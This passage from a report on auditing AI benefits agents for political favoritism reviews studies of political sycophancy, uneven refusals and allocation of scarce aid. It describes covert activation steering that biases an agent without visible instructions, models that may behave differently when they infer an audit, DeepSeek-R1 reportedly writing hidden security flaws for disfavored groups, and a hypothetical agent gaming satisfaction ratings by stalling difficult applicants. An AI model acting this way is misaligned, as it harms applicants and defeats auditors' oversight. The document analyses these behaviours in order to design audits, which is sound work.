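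Tam then altered the numbers while the model was writing, adding a multiple of w to push it toward the Republican end or subtracting one to push it the other way. Tam gave it the opening "Medicare for All would". When pushed left, the model wrote that every American would get comprehensive insurance. When pushed right, it wrote that theплан would be "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed this to a real Republican congressman, in words that Tam could not trace to him. Some ordinary advice also changed. For the best places to move to, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and other inexpensive cities when pushed right. Its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed.

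Tam concludes that the model fits its output to the politics it infers in a user. The experiment doesn't establish this, because Tam, rather than a user's words, shifted the model's output. It doesn't show that a user's own words would shift the output as much, or that the model helps one side's users less. It also covers only one small model, and politicians' tweets may be a poor guide to how ordinary applicants write.

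The technique is concerning because someone with access to an open model's internal numbers could use it to bias a benefits agent without writing any instruction. An auditor who read the agent's instructions would find nothing wrong. Subtracting the partisan direction does not reliably remove the bias. When Tam subtracted the direction entirely, some answers became neutral, but the one on Medicare for All still called the plan "a step back for patient care".

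### Whom six assistants answer

Timoneda tested six systems from six developers in 7,500 conversations. The design borrows from the paired tests of officials. In most conversations, a scripted user first revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk. The user then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda published the design before collecting the data. Two language models scored the answers and agreed on 94 percent of them.

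Earlier audits mostly ignored refusals or recorded only explicit ones. Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal whenever the system declined to take a position, even if it set out both sides. The broader definition matters because refusals made up most of the answers on abortion, and some systems refused some users more often than others.

| System | Abortion answers refused | Positions it took (0 = always illegal, 10 = always legal) |
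|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7% | Averaged from 4.8 to 8.4 depending on the user, and followed the user's side |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 92% | Moderate on average, and given almost only to strong conservatives |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 85% | Averaged from 0.1 to 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 76% | Averaged from 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (Mistral) | 78% | Averaged from 6.7 to 8.4 |
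| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | None |

Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and every other group at most 5 percent of the time. If Timoneda had scored refusals as a neutral 5, Claude and Gemma would both have looked centrist, though only Gemma treated everyone alike. A benefits agent could discriminate in the same way by telling the mayor's supporters whether they are likely to qualify, while telling opponents that it can't give individual advice and that they should call the office. Each reply would look proper on its own, and no applicant would know that others had received an answer.

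The figures for refusals are more reliable than those for the positions the systems took, because some systems rarely took one. Only 65 of Claude's answers did, and Claude could be moving toward its users' views or away from them, depending on the positions it would have taken in the rest. GPT's tendency to follow its users is much better established, because it held up even when Timoneda assigned every refusal the score that would most weaken it.

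Refusing the direct question didn't always keep a system neutral. DeepSeek refused about three quarters of the abortion questions, but only after replying to the user's small talk. Its last reply before the question averaged 2.9 on the scale when the user was a strong conservative and 6.9 when the user was a strong liberal. Audits of a benefits agent should include the conversation before the decision, in which the agent may encourage or subtly discourage the applicant.

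How much the systems adapted also depended on the subject. All six agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so all of them can adapt, but they don't on every topic. On climate change, where the evidence is strong, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave skeptics and believers nearly identical answers. Gemma often declined to answer skeptics, while Grok moved toward their view. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, Grok's answers averaged 6.8 with the strongest skeptics and 9.6 with users who had revealed nothing. All six systems condemned Nazism, even to a sympathizer.

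Like the climate question, whether an applicant meets a published income limit has a correct answer that a model can stick to. Whether a broken boiler counts as an emergency is more open to judgment, and developers who trained a model to be careful about abortion may never have considered questions like this.

Updates can change which users a model sides with. Timoneda had saved the same abortion conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026, five months before the test of Grok 4.3. The older version usually refused until the user pressed twice, and then sided with liberals and conservatives alike, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. The newer one still sided with conservatives but gave strong liberals answers between 3.9 and 4.7. With refusals counted as neutral, the overall averages were 5.10 and 4.72, so an ordinary bias score would barely have shown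 the change. xAI's leadership has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" assistants, but Timoneda can't say whether the company intended this shift. An office that monitors only its agent's overall approval rate could likewise miss an update that moved approvals from one party's supporters to the other's.

### Whose arguments the models accept

Users also argue with assistants, as applicants do when they appeal a decision. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models give in more readily to one political side. The researchers ran nearly 150,000 controlled conversations in which simulated users debated political statements with four open models, three from Alibaba's Qwen family and one Llama. They also rebuilt 5,376 real debates from the website Debate.org. They mainly measured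 adoption, meaning that the model accepted or expanded on the user's argument.

The models adopted left-leaning users' arguments more often throughout. In the conversations rebuilt from real debates, they ended up adopting the arguments of 39 percent of left-wing users and 15.5 percent of right-wing ones. Adjusting for differences such as expertise and how far the user was from the model's starting position reduced the gap to 7.6 percentage points. Adoption rose as a conversation went on, but the order of the groups stayed the same.

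To test whether the models were simply agreeing with left-wing positions, Elbouanani and colleagues had users from across the spectrum defend the same position. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it expands the state. The models were still 13.6 points more likely to adopt the left-wing user's argument. The gap persisted when two opposing users took part in the same conversation, which suggests that the models weren't just agreeing with whoever spoke last.

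This design can't fully separate the effect of who is speaking from the effect of what they argue. The two opponents of the tax gave different reasons, and a model swayed more by the reason about workers would show the same gap even if the speaker's identity had no effect. In a strict paired test, both would make the same argument and differ only in a stated affiliation. Similarly, an agent handling benefits might reject appeals because they come from opposition supporters, or because they are written in a style that opposition supporters happen to use. The applicants lose in both cases, but removing party names from the files would not help in the second.

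The lean was also fairly easy to change. Elbouanani and colleagues retrained two Qwen models on 52,304 matching articles, once from Wikipedia and once from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. After the Wikipedia training, the smaller model adopted left-wing users' arguments 13.1 points more often than right-wing users', and the larger one 8.6 points more often. After the Grokipedia training, the gap slightly reversed in the smaller model (−1.2 points) and almost disappeared in the larger one (0.1 points). Nobody had told either model to favor anyone, and the articles didn't discuss how to treat users.

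A government could supply such material itself. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers trained a model on 64,000 examples of text scripted by the Chinese state. The model called China an autocracy before the training and described it as democratic afterward. This experiment measured what the model said about a government, while Elbouanani and colleagues measured how models responded to users of different politics. No study here has trained a model on official propaganda and then checked whether it treats the government's critics worse.

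The studies don't support a general claim that language models favor the left. Timoneda found that Claude answered conservatives more often and that Grok sided with them, while most of the other systems leaned toward liberals.

### Labels and opinions

A benefits agent could learn an applicant's politics from a party register or from what the applicant writes. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of information in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items about policy disputes. Some prompts stated the user's political group, some included the user's opinion, and others had both or neither. A panel of three language models scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

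A group label alone moved all 13 models toward the view expected of that group, but the models most sensitive to labels tended to be the least sensitive to users' stated opinions. For each model, Fu and colleagues measured the difference between its shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning users. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the difference was 15.8 points with labels and −5.2 with opinions, so Kimi moved away from what users had said. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 4.6 with labels and 10.3 with opinions. When a user labeled conservative had just argued for the left-wing side, Kimi shifted 6.9 points to the right.

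Across the 13 models, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.76, where −1 is a perfect reversal. That figure is imprecise because there are only 13 models. The labels described each group's age and ethnicity as well as its politics, so the models may have been responding partly to demographics. The result is still a good reason to vary an applicant's record and remarks separately, as the Chinese experiment on county governments already suggested.

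The effects of labels and opinions also overlapped. Once a label had shifted a model's answers, an opinion shifted them little further. A test in which every file shows the applicant's party could therefore miss an agent that rewards praise. Auditors need some files with only a party record and others with only a remark. Judges were less likely to flag an answer as one-sided when a label had shifted it than when an opinion had, so favoritism based on records may also be harder to notice by reading the replies.

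### When the work gets worse

Whether an agent agrees with an applicant doesn't show how well it serves her. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring service, though they vary the topic rather than the user. They ask models to do the same task for matching topics on the left and right, such as criticizing socialism and criticizing capitalism. In one example, GPT-5.5 gave a long critique of Christianity but refused to attack Islam in the same way and offered a shorter, more hedged critique.

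Their measure of helpfulness scores each answer separately and reports the average, so a model that fully helps one side and half helps the other gets 75 percent, the same as a model that gives both sides 75 percent of the help they need. An audit of a benefits agent should avoid this weakness. Their remedy is more promising. Training a Qwen model on about 1,000 prompts, with rewards for balanced and useful answers, raised its helpfulness score from 52 to 95 percent and its score for even-handed language from 21 to 62 percent.

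Code is easier to grade than political commentary, because a security flaw is a defect whatever the customer's politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike gave it 50 coding tasks and varied an irrelevant phrase in the instructions, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China bans. With 121 different wordings and five attempts at each task, the tests took 30,250 requests per model. Another language model graded the code, and on 85 samples it agreed with a human grader 91 percent of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

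When the prompt had no added phrase, 19 percent of R1's programs had serious vulnerabilities. Lawfare puts the comparable figure for a Western open model at 16 percent, so R1's baseline rate was not unusually high. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike also reports that R1 wrote significantly less secure code when requests mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong.

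The flaws were not obvious to a customer. In one case R1 wrote a payment program for a Tibetan institution that exposed secret values and wasn't valid code, yet described it as following "PayPal's best practices". When CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur community, R1 built one that worked but let anybody open the administrator's page. Sites for a football fan club also had flaws, though less severe. A benefits agent could fail people in a similar way, for instance by drafting a polite appeal that leaves out the one fact that would win it, and the applicant might still be satisfied with the service.

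R1 also refused 45 percent of requests for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always fulfilled them. It often wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the model itself.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things. Those associations could then have affected unrelated work, which researchers call emergent misalignment. If so, R1 is the closest example in these experiments of an agent learning political favoritism without being told to. The government would have required only loyal speech, and the worse service for disfavored groups would have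 been an accident.

CrowdStrike did not test this explanation. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which covers an earlier release of the findings, mentions three others: deliberate sabotage, a special effort to please American customers, and a shortage of training material from places like Tibet. It also reports that R1 did worst for the Islamic State, producing flaws in 42.1 percent of programs and refusing 61 percent of requests. Many models would be reluctant to help that group, so R1 may do worse for any group with a bad reputation in its training data, whether or not the group opposes the Chinese government.

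### How far to trust the DeepSeek result

The Tibet figure is weak evidence of political bias because the wording added an industrial control system as well as Tibet. Fifty tasks with five attempts each make 250 programs per wording, so 27.2 percent is 68 flawed programs, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. According to Tom's Hardware, R1's rate for industrial control systems with no group or place named was 22.8 percent, or 57 programs. If both reports describe the same tests, Tibet accounts for only 11 extra flawed programs, a gap that chance could easily produce. The wider pattern is harder to dismiss, because several politically sensitive terms raised the rate. With 120 altered wordings, though, about six would differ significantly from the baseline by chance.

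CrowdStrike also sells security products, including protection for AI systems, and benefits when companies worry about insecure code. This makes independent replication more important, though it is no reason to reject the results. A team that posted on the forum LessWrong under the name gersonkroiz tried to replicate them and failed. The team used a grading model to answer simple yes-or-no questions about specific vulnerabilities, and saw no noticeable difference between two trigger phrases and a neutral one. DeepSeek also solved ordinary programming problems normally, and began to refuse them only when the prompt described the customer as affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group". The failed replication weakens CrowdStrike's finding but doesn't refute it, because the team had no security background and lacked many details of CrowdStrike's design.

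By contrast, Booz Allen Hamilton's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compared four Chinese models with one American model and found that three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. One produced 130 percent more vulnerabilities, while the American model showed no such effect. All the Chinese models also refused tasks on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party but completed identical tasks about Russia. The coding test is the most relevant comparison because it changed the user's apparent employer, not just the topic. However, Booz Allen is a US government contractor and has its own interest in the dangers of Chinese software.

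Changing the stated industry doesn't seem to be enough to make code worse. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested seven models on the same kinds of task, worded either neutrally or with the vocabulary of sectors such as energy, defense and government. Automatic checkers flagged 14.0 percent of the programs from neutral prompts and 11.4 percent of those from sector-specific ones, a difference that chance could explain. The prompts named no political groups, so the study didn't test CrowdStrike's claim. DeepSeek-R1, one of the seven models, produced code for only 43 percent of prompts, so there is little of its code to compare.

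It is also unclear whether newer DeepSeek models behave like R1. CAISI (2026), a US government center that evaluates AI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed its capabilities about eight months behind the frontier, but capability results don't show whether the model shares R1's behavior. For now, the evidence is stronger for open refusals than for hidden flaws, and customers who are refused at least know to look elsewhere.

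### What a test of a benefits agent would measure

None of these studies shows clientelism, even under the wide definition that requires no explicit bargain. Unlike an emergency fund, agreement and information don't run out when a model gives them to more people. Separate research tests how models divide a limited budget. The users in these experiments also had opinions about abortion, taxes or the climate, but they weren't supporters or opponents of whoever ran the service, and none gained a public benefit by backing a government. The coding tests measured the quality of work, but customers could not get better work by changing their allegiance.

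A test of the town's benefits agent should begin with outcomes that matter to applicants, such as whether the agent approves the grant, how much it awards, how many documents it demands, how long the applicant waits, and whether it sends the file to a fraud investigator. The auditor should also count how often the agent refers applicants to a human or fails to mention another benefit, since both can work like Timoneda's polite refusals. Experienced caseworkers who don't know the applicant's politics could decide in advance on a good outcome for each file. The auditor could then check whether the agent makes more mistakes against one side, as CrowdStrike did with code.

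The auditor also has to vary who is in power. An agent that always prefers left-wing applicants is biased, but it rewards loyalty only if its preference changes with the government. Suppose the auditor runs the same files twice, once with instructions that name a mayor from party A and once with a mayor from party B, and finds these approval rates:

| Mayor's party | Supporters of A | Supporters of B | Gap in favor of A |
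|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| B | 66% | 60% | 6 points |

The agent's constant lean toward party A is the average of the two gaps, (10 + 6) / 2 = 8 points. Its bonus for supporting the party in power is half the difference between them, (10 − 6) / 2 = 2 points. An auditor who tested only under the first mayor would have mistaken the whole 10-point gap for a reward for loyalty. That conclusion would have been correct if the second gap had been −10 points.

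Testing whether political support earns a benefit requires applicants who change their behavior. The auditor could create applicants with identical files and have all of them complain about the mayor in their first request. A month later, half would praise the mayor in a second request and the other half would praise the local library. If the agent keeps a record of both requests and then gives better treatment to those who praised the mayor, applicants can recover good service by showing support, which gives them a reason to do so. A third group could show whether praising the agent works as well as praising the mayor.

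## Experiments on how language models share out scarce aid

If $10,000 is left in an emergency fund and five families qualify, whoever divides the money must decide whose claim matters most, and the published rules often don't settle this. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) describes three principles that institutions use: helping the people in greatest need, those who will be best off afterward, or those who will gain most.

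These principles can conflict. Suppose an office measures well-being from 0 to 100 and has one grant to give, which would take Ana from 10 to 30, Ben from 40 to 80, or Carla from 70 to 90. Ana has the greatest need, Ben would gain the most, and Carla would end up best off. An official who can choose the principle case by case can give a respectable reason for helping almost any friend.

### Five grounds for judging claimants

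People also judge whether claimants deserve help. Das recalls a Seattle committee that decided who would get dialysis in the 1960s, relying heavily on its members' ideas of social worth. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tests whether language models make similar judgments, using five grounds that researchers identified from surveys of how people in Western countries judge welfare claimants.

| Ground | What people ask about the claimant | What Lukk's test did with it |
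|---|---|---|
| Control | Did they cause their own hardship? | Varied the explanation for the hardship |
| Attitude | Are they grateful and compliant? | Kept a thankful closing in every appeal |
| Reciprocity | Have they contributed, or will they? | Left it unstated |
| Identity | Are they one of us? | Varied names that suggest race and gender |
| Need | How badly off are they? | Varied the kind of need: medical costs, rent or education |

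Deference would matter mainly through attitude. Loyalty could matter through identity, if the agent treats the mayor's supporters as "us", or through reciprocity, if it counts campaigning for the mayor as a contribution to the town. A model that has learned ordinary ideas about who deserves help could therefore favor either trait without being told to.

### Dividing $10,000

Lukk wrote 75 appeals by hand, modeled on real campaigns from the fundraising site GoFundMe, and combined them with names suggesting four racial groups and two genders to produce 600 appeals. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked small groups of appeals, and divided $10,000 among the people in each group.

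The reason for the hardship had by far the largest effect. In one set of appeals, the writer can't drive to work and has fallen behind on rent. Depending on the version, the car was wrecked in an accident, broke down after the writer ignored engine trouble, or crashed while the writer was driving drunk. Across all the stories, people whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more on average than people who had made an ordinary mistake. Those people received $691 more than people with a stigmatized cause such as drunk driving. Both differences are large relative to the average share in these tests, $2,000.

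People whose need had a stigmatized cause received $795 more (plausible range $355 to $1,234) if they described trying to put things right. The drunk driver, for example, adds, "I take responsibility and have started counselling". Lukk treats this as part of control, but the sentence also shows contrition, which is close to deference. The test can't separate the effect of getting counseling from that of sounding sorry. An applicant can easily write such a sentence without meaning it, so an agent that trusts it would pay people for accepting blame.

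A few words in the instructions changed how much these judgments counted. In a subset of the tests, the median model gave $100 more to people who were making amends than to people who weren't. When Lukk told the models to give money to whoever was "most deserving of support", the difference rose to $467. A mayor's office could make moral judgments count for much more in an agent's decisions by adding a phrase that most readers would find harmless.

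The effects of race were smaller and changed with the task. When models rated appeals one at a time, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white ones. When they ranked appeals side by side, Black and white claimants did about equally well, while Asian claimants placed slightly lower than white ones. An auditor should therefore test a model on the same task the office gives it, since single ratings would be a poor guide to how an agent divides a fund.

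### Obvious and disguised tests

Lukk also varied how obvious the test's purpose was. In the transparent version, four people told the same story and only their names differed. Nearly every model gave each of them $2,500, and the median model did so every time. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which split the money equally in only about a third of the tests that varied race. The average gap between white claimants and other groups was $36.

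In the disguised version, each person had a different story, and Lukk rotated the names among the stories. The median model split the money equally in only 2 percent of the race tests. The race gap rose to $121, about 5 percent of an average share, and the gender gap rose from $25 to $102.

An auditor could use the same design to look for political favoritism. Suppose an agent divides $1,000 between a supporter of the mayor with a broken boiler and an opponent who has lost a job, and then the auditor swaps their stories:

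| Test | Broken boiler | Lost job |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter has the boiler story | $600 to the supporter | $400 to the opponent |
| Opponent has the boiler story | $560 to the opponent | $440 to the supporter |

The supporter averages $520 and the opponent $480, so support for the mayor is worth $40. The boiler story is worth $160 more than the job story, but this difference cancels out in the averages because each person tells each story once. Neither test on its own looks like a comparison of supporters and opponents.

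Lukk offers several explanations for the equal splits. The models may have recognized an audit and behaved better, or they may have responded to a pattern that resembles the bias tests in their training without working out its purpose. They may also have split the money equally because that is fair when people's needs are the same. But the models rarely did so when appeals differed only in how much the person was to blame, so equal splitting seems specific to race and gender.

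Some of the increase from $36 to $121 could be due to chance. The measure ignores which group gains, so random variation tends to push it up, and this variation is greater when the stories differ. Even so, the results are a good reason not to rely on obvious comparisons. Lukk didn't test political affiliation, so it is unknown whether models would split money equally between supporters and opponents.

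Models can also adjust their answers to who they think is testing them. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models on questions from three common political surveys. All six leaned left under the usual prompt, but their answers shifted a lot when the prompt presented the person asking as a conservative Republican. If an agent guesses that an outside auditor cares about fairness, its answers may not show how it behaves when the mayor's staff use it. Auditors can reduce this risk by submitting ordinary applications through the normal channel and putting supporters and opponents in separate conversations where the office's task allows it.

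### Does gratitude or praise help?

Every appeal in Lukk's test thanks the reader, so the test can't show whether gratitude helps. It seems to help with human givers. *How to Ask for a Favor* (2014) examined requests for help in an online community and found that gratitude was the only one of 19 features of politeness clearly linked to success. People who expressed gratitude weren't clearly more likely to help someone else later, so the givers may have been rewarding the words more than any real difference in character. Models trained on human writing might have learned the same habit, but the tests that come closest to examining deference give mixed results.

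In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) had four models handle product returns under Amazon's real returns policy, which leaves terms such as "unused" open to interpretation. Each model handled all 400 combinations of 40 return requests and 10 simulated customers. Another model scored how well each conversation served the customer's goals and the company's interests. More agreeable customers did slightly worse, the opposite of what would happen if the models rewarded deference, while more neurotic and extraverted customers did slightly better.

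The correlation with agreeableness was tiny (−0.054) and came from only 10 invented customers, so another trait that the agreeable customers happened to share could have caused it. Agreeableness also isn't the same as gratitude. An agreeable customer may accept a poor offer because she dislikes arguing, so the correlation could arise without the agent favoring anyone.

The study does show that an unclear policy leaves agents considerable discretion. All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2 percent of the cases, and two human judges who reviewed a sample of the cases also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were reasonable. An agent could favor polite or impolite customers in such cases without breaking a clear rule.

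Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested praise of the decision-maker in *Can You Trick the Grader?* by asking models to grade incorrect solutions to math problems. They added sentences irrelevant to the math, such as a compliment on the grader's expertise. Across four models and six sets of problems, praise raised the average grade in 16 of 24 comparisons. A fair coin flipped 24 times would land heads at least 16 times in about 8 percent of trials. Where praise raised the grade, the average increase was only 1.2 percent, or about 0.04 points on a grade of 3.5.

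Other appeals worked better. Mentioning the effort behind a solution and asking the grader to take it into account raised the grade in 23 comparisons, while pleading difficult circumstances did so in only 7. A math grader should ignore both, but a benefits agent often has to consider difficult circumstances, so it could react quite differently to such a plea.

Rudeness may also make a model more prone to errors. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared polite, neutral and very rude versions of exam questions. Models were usually less accurate on the very rude versions, but most of the differences were small enough to be chance. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) found that tone changed accuracy by less than 2 percent for ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by 11.1 percent for GPT-5 nano and 12.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The best tone varied, and rude prompts sometimes did better than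 polite ones. An office that chose a small model to save money might therefore make more mistakes on some people's claims because of how they write.

Emotion unrelated to a claim for aid can also influence a model. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) presented neutral descriptions of hardship, such as a patient who needs $225 for home oxygen, and asked whether public assistance should rise, fall or stay the same. Like people, many models recommended more assistance when the researchers had first introduced an unrelated sadness.

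None of these experiments varied gratitude in requests for scarce public aid, but a small change to Lukk's materials would do so. A researcher could replace some of the thankful closings with a neutral sentence of the same length, and others with a demand for a prompt decision. The researcher would need separate versions thanking the agent, the mayor and the town's taxpayers, because only thanking the mayor hints at politics. The stories should rotate among the versions so that the comparison isn't obvious.

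### Ranking homeless households

An emergency fund may need to rank applicants instead of dividing money among them. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) had two language models rank homeless households in St. Louis by vulnerability, using real answers to official questionnaires. The data covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people.

The models compared households two at a time, covering about 40 percent of all possible pairs, and a formula combined the results into a ranking. The formula works roughly like a walk from household to household in which each step tends to lead to one that the model judged more vulnerable. The households where the walk spends the most time rank highest.

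When the researchers repeated the process, the order changed a lot. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the match between Llama's two rankings was 0.25 for single adults, 0.13 for families and 0.20 for young people. DeepSeek's figures were 0.48, 0.28 and 0.03. Some of the difference may come from the two runs comparing different pairs, but a family would still have reason to object if its place depended on which pairs were compared.

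The models' rankings also differed from the official vulnerability score. Llama's had a slight negative correlation with it in all three groups, while DeepSeek's had only a weak positive one. The models weren't necessarily wrong, because critics say the score is biased and oversimplifies people's needs. The researchers therefore checked how well the score and the rankings matched who had received intensive housing support. Among single adults, a household that received support had a higher official score than one that didn't about 69 percent of the time. Llama ranked the recipient higher about 62 percent of the time and DeepSeek about 52 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent. For families and young people, neither the score nor the models did much better than guessing.

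Missing answers affected how both models ranked families and young people, though not in a consistent direction. This matters for deference because some people leave questions blank on purpose. An agent that treats a blank as a lack of cooperation would penalize applicants who don't want to tell the government about their drug use or time in jail.

In a separate task, eight models, most of them larger, chose which of two households should get longer-term housing. Given only predictions of who would become homeless again, seven favored the household at lower risk. St. Louis is supposed to put the most vulnerable first, so their choices in effect followed a different principle of justice. An office might not notice unless it checked.

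The ranking results come from two small models, because the researchers wouldn't send confidential records to an outside company. These results are weak evidence of how the best models of 2026 would behave. But a benefits office with the same privacy concern might also choose a small model it can run on its own computers.

Unstable rankings make favoritism easier, because an official can rerun the agent until a friend does well. The instability is not itself favoritism, since chance helps opponents as often as supporters. If each run gave the friend an independent 20 percent chance of a high place, 10 runs would give an 89 percent chance of at least one good result. The official could keep that list and truthfully say that the AI had produced it. An office can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance, combining the results of all of them and keeping a log that its own staff can't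 edit.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separate changes between runs from contradictions within a run. A model contradicts itself if it puts Ana ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Carla, and Carla ahead of Ana. The researchers count these circles and compare the total with the largest number possible:

consistency = 1 − circles found / most circles possible

Five applicants can produce at most five circles, so two circles give a consistency of 0.6. Llama contradicted itself least in all four datasets, which included emergency-room patients and homeless households. Qwen's rankings changed least between runs, but it contradicted itself most in three of the four datasets. An office that checked for only one of these faults could easily choose a model with the other.

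Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass both checks and still be biased. An agent that always put the mayor's supporters first and ordered the rest by income could be perfectly consistent and produce the same list every time. These checks can show whether an agent applies a stable standard, but the office needs a separate test of whether that standard is fair.

### Group labels in hidden instructions

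Whoever deploys a model can write a system prompt, standing instructions that take precedence over the user's messages and that the user normally can't see. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the system prompt identifies the user as a member of a group. They used 50 group labels, nine of them political, such as "conservative" and "socialist". They had six commercial models rank four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, including disaster response and organ transplants.

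The rankings changed when a label was present, even though it described the person asking rather than the people who needed help. In five of the six models, a label in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those given without a label than the same label did in the user's message. In a transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third patients depending on whether the system prompt or the user's message said that the user was Black.

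The comparison is flawed because the system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message contained only the label. This extra instruction could account for some of the difference that Neumann and colleagues attribute to position. The results also don't show favoritism toward any group, because the study measured how much the order changed, not whose cases moved up.

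The closest parallel at a benefits office would be a caseworker who asks the agent to rank applicants. If the system prompt contains a profile of each caseworker, the same applicants could be ranked differently depending on who asks. An auditor should therefore test different caseworker profiles with the same applicants, as well as varying the applicants. Reading the whole system prompt also helps, but it may be hard to arrange because, as Neumann and colleagues point out, the model's developer and the companies that adapt it can each add instructions that the others don't see.

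### An agent trained on satisfaction ratings

An agent could learn to favor deferential applicants even if its original model had no such habit, though nobody has reported a benefits agent learning this. Suppose applicants rate the agent from 1 to 5, and its developers train it to raise its average rating. In this invented example, deferential applicants give 4.6 and others give 4.0 for the same service.

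If the agent can choose its cases, it can raise its average rating by choosing deferential people. Suppose 200 people are waiting, half of them deferential, and the agent has time for 100. Choosing at random would give an average rating of 4.3. Choosing only deferential people would give 4.6, although nobody would receive better service.

Even without formal power to turn anyone away, the agent could keep asking a difficult applicant for more documents until she gave up, or pass her to a human colleague whose ratings the developers count separately. Many organizations ask for a rating only when a case is finished, so people who give up never lower the average rating.

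If the agent must serve everyone and everyone gives a rating, the higher starting point no longer matters. What matters is how much each person's rating rises in return for extra effort. Suppose the agent serves 100 deferential applicants and 100 others, and can send 100 follow-up messages, at most one per person:

| What one follow-up message adds to a rating | Average if deferential people get the messages | Average if the others get them |
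|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for deferential people, 0.3 for others | 4.35 | 4.45 |
| 0.3 for deferential people, 0.1 for others | 4.45 | 4.35 |

The agent gains by favoring deferential people only if their ratings rise more for the same effort. Their ratings may instead rise less, because a rating of 4.6 can rise by only 0.4 before reaching the maximum of 5, while a rating of 4.0 can rise by 1. Training on satisfaction could then lead the agent to favor people who complain. But if some applicants would give a 4 whatever the agent did, effort spent on them would not raise its ratings, and it would learn to neglect them.

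The same process could favor people loyal to the mayor. If the mayor's supporters think better of the mayor's office and rate its agent more generously, the agent could come to favor them as it did the deferential applicants in the example, even if it has no record of their politics. This doesn't require sycophancy, because the agent could be equally blunt with everyone it served.

The office can remove most of the agent's incentive to choose among applicants by assigning cases in a fixed order and counting everyone who contacts the agent, including people who give up. It could also subtract the rating that each kind of applicant usually gives, so that a 4.6 from a generous person counts for no more than a 4.0 from a strict one. But it would then have to record how generous people are, and a mayor could use that record to find grateful voters. A safer check is to compare the share of deferential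 messages among people who first contact the agent with the share among people whose cases it completes. A large rise could mean that the agent favors deferential applicants, but impatient applicants may also give up sooner on their own, so the rise would justify a paired test.

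## Case reports on benefits, disaster aid and policing

Venezuela's government has a database that holds much of what an AI service agent would need to favor loyal citizens. Most Venezuelans know it through the Fatherland card, an identity card with a scannable code, which President Nicolás Maduro introduced in December 2016. In the United States and elsewhere, officials have used much simpler tools to withhold disaster aid or police protection for political reasons, or been suspected of doing so. Reports on such cases describe real decisions about benefits, which tests of language models can't, but they depend on what somebody happened to disclose.

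### The Fatherland card

The database began as a way to track food parcels. In 2016 the government hired the Mexico-based company Soltein to design a platform for this, and the next year it hired the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE to build a larger one. Reuters reporters reviewed confidential contracts and interviewed dozens of current and former employees for a 2018 investigation that the Taipei Times published. They reported that ZTE had developed the codes on the cards, sold servers to the government and started work on a payment app. Some ZTE staff worked inside Cantv, the state telecommunications company that manages the database. The head of ZTE's Venezuelan unit said the company had no role in how the government collected or used the data.

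According to employees and screenshots, the database covered people's families, jobs, income, property, medical history, state benefits, social media, party membership and whether they had voted. Hackers who broke into it in May 2017 also found records of pet ownership and of participation in ruling-party events, which has no bearing on whether a family needs food.

The government said people needed the card for pensions, medicine, food parcels and subsidized fuel. Benito Urrea, a 76-year-old diabetic, told Reuters that a state doctor had refused him an insulin prescription and called him "right wing" because he had not enrolled. Reuters could not reach the doctor. A commission headed by an opposition lawmaker concluded that some people were not getting food parcels because they had no card.

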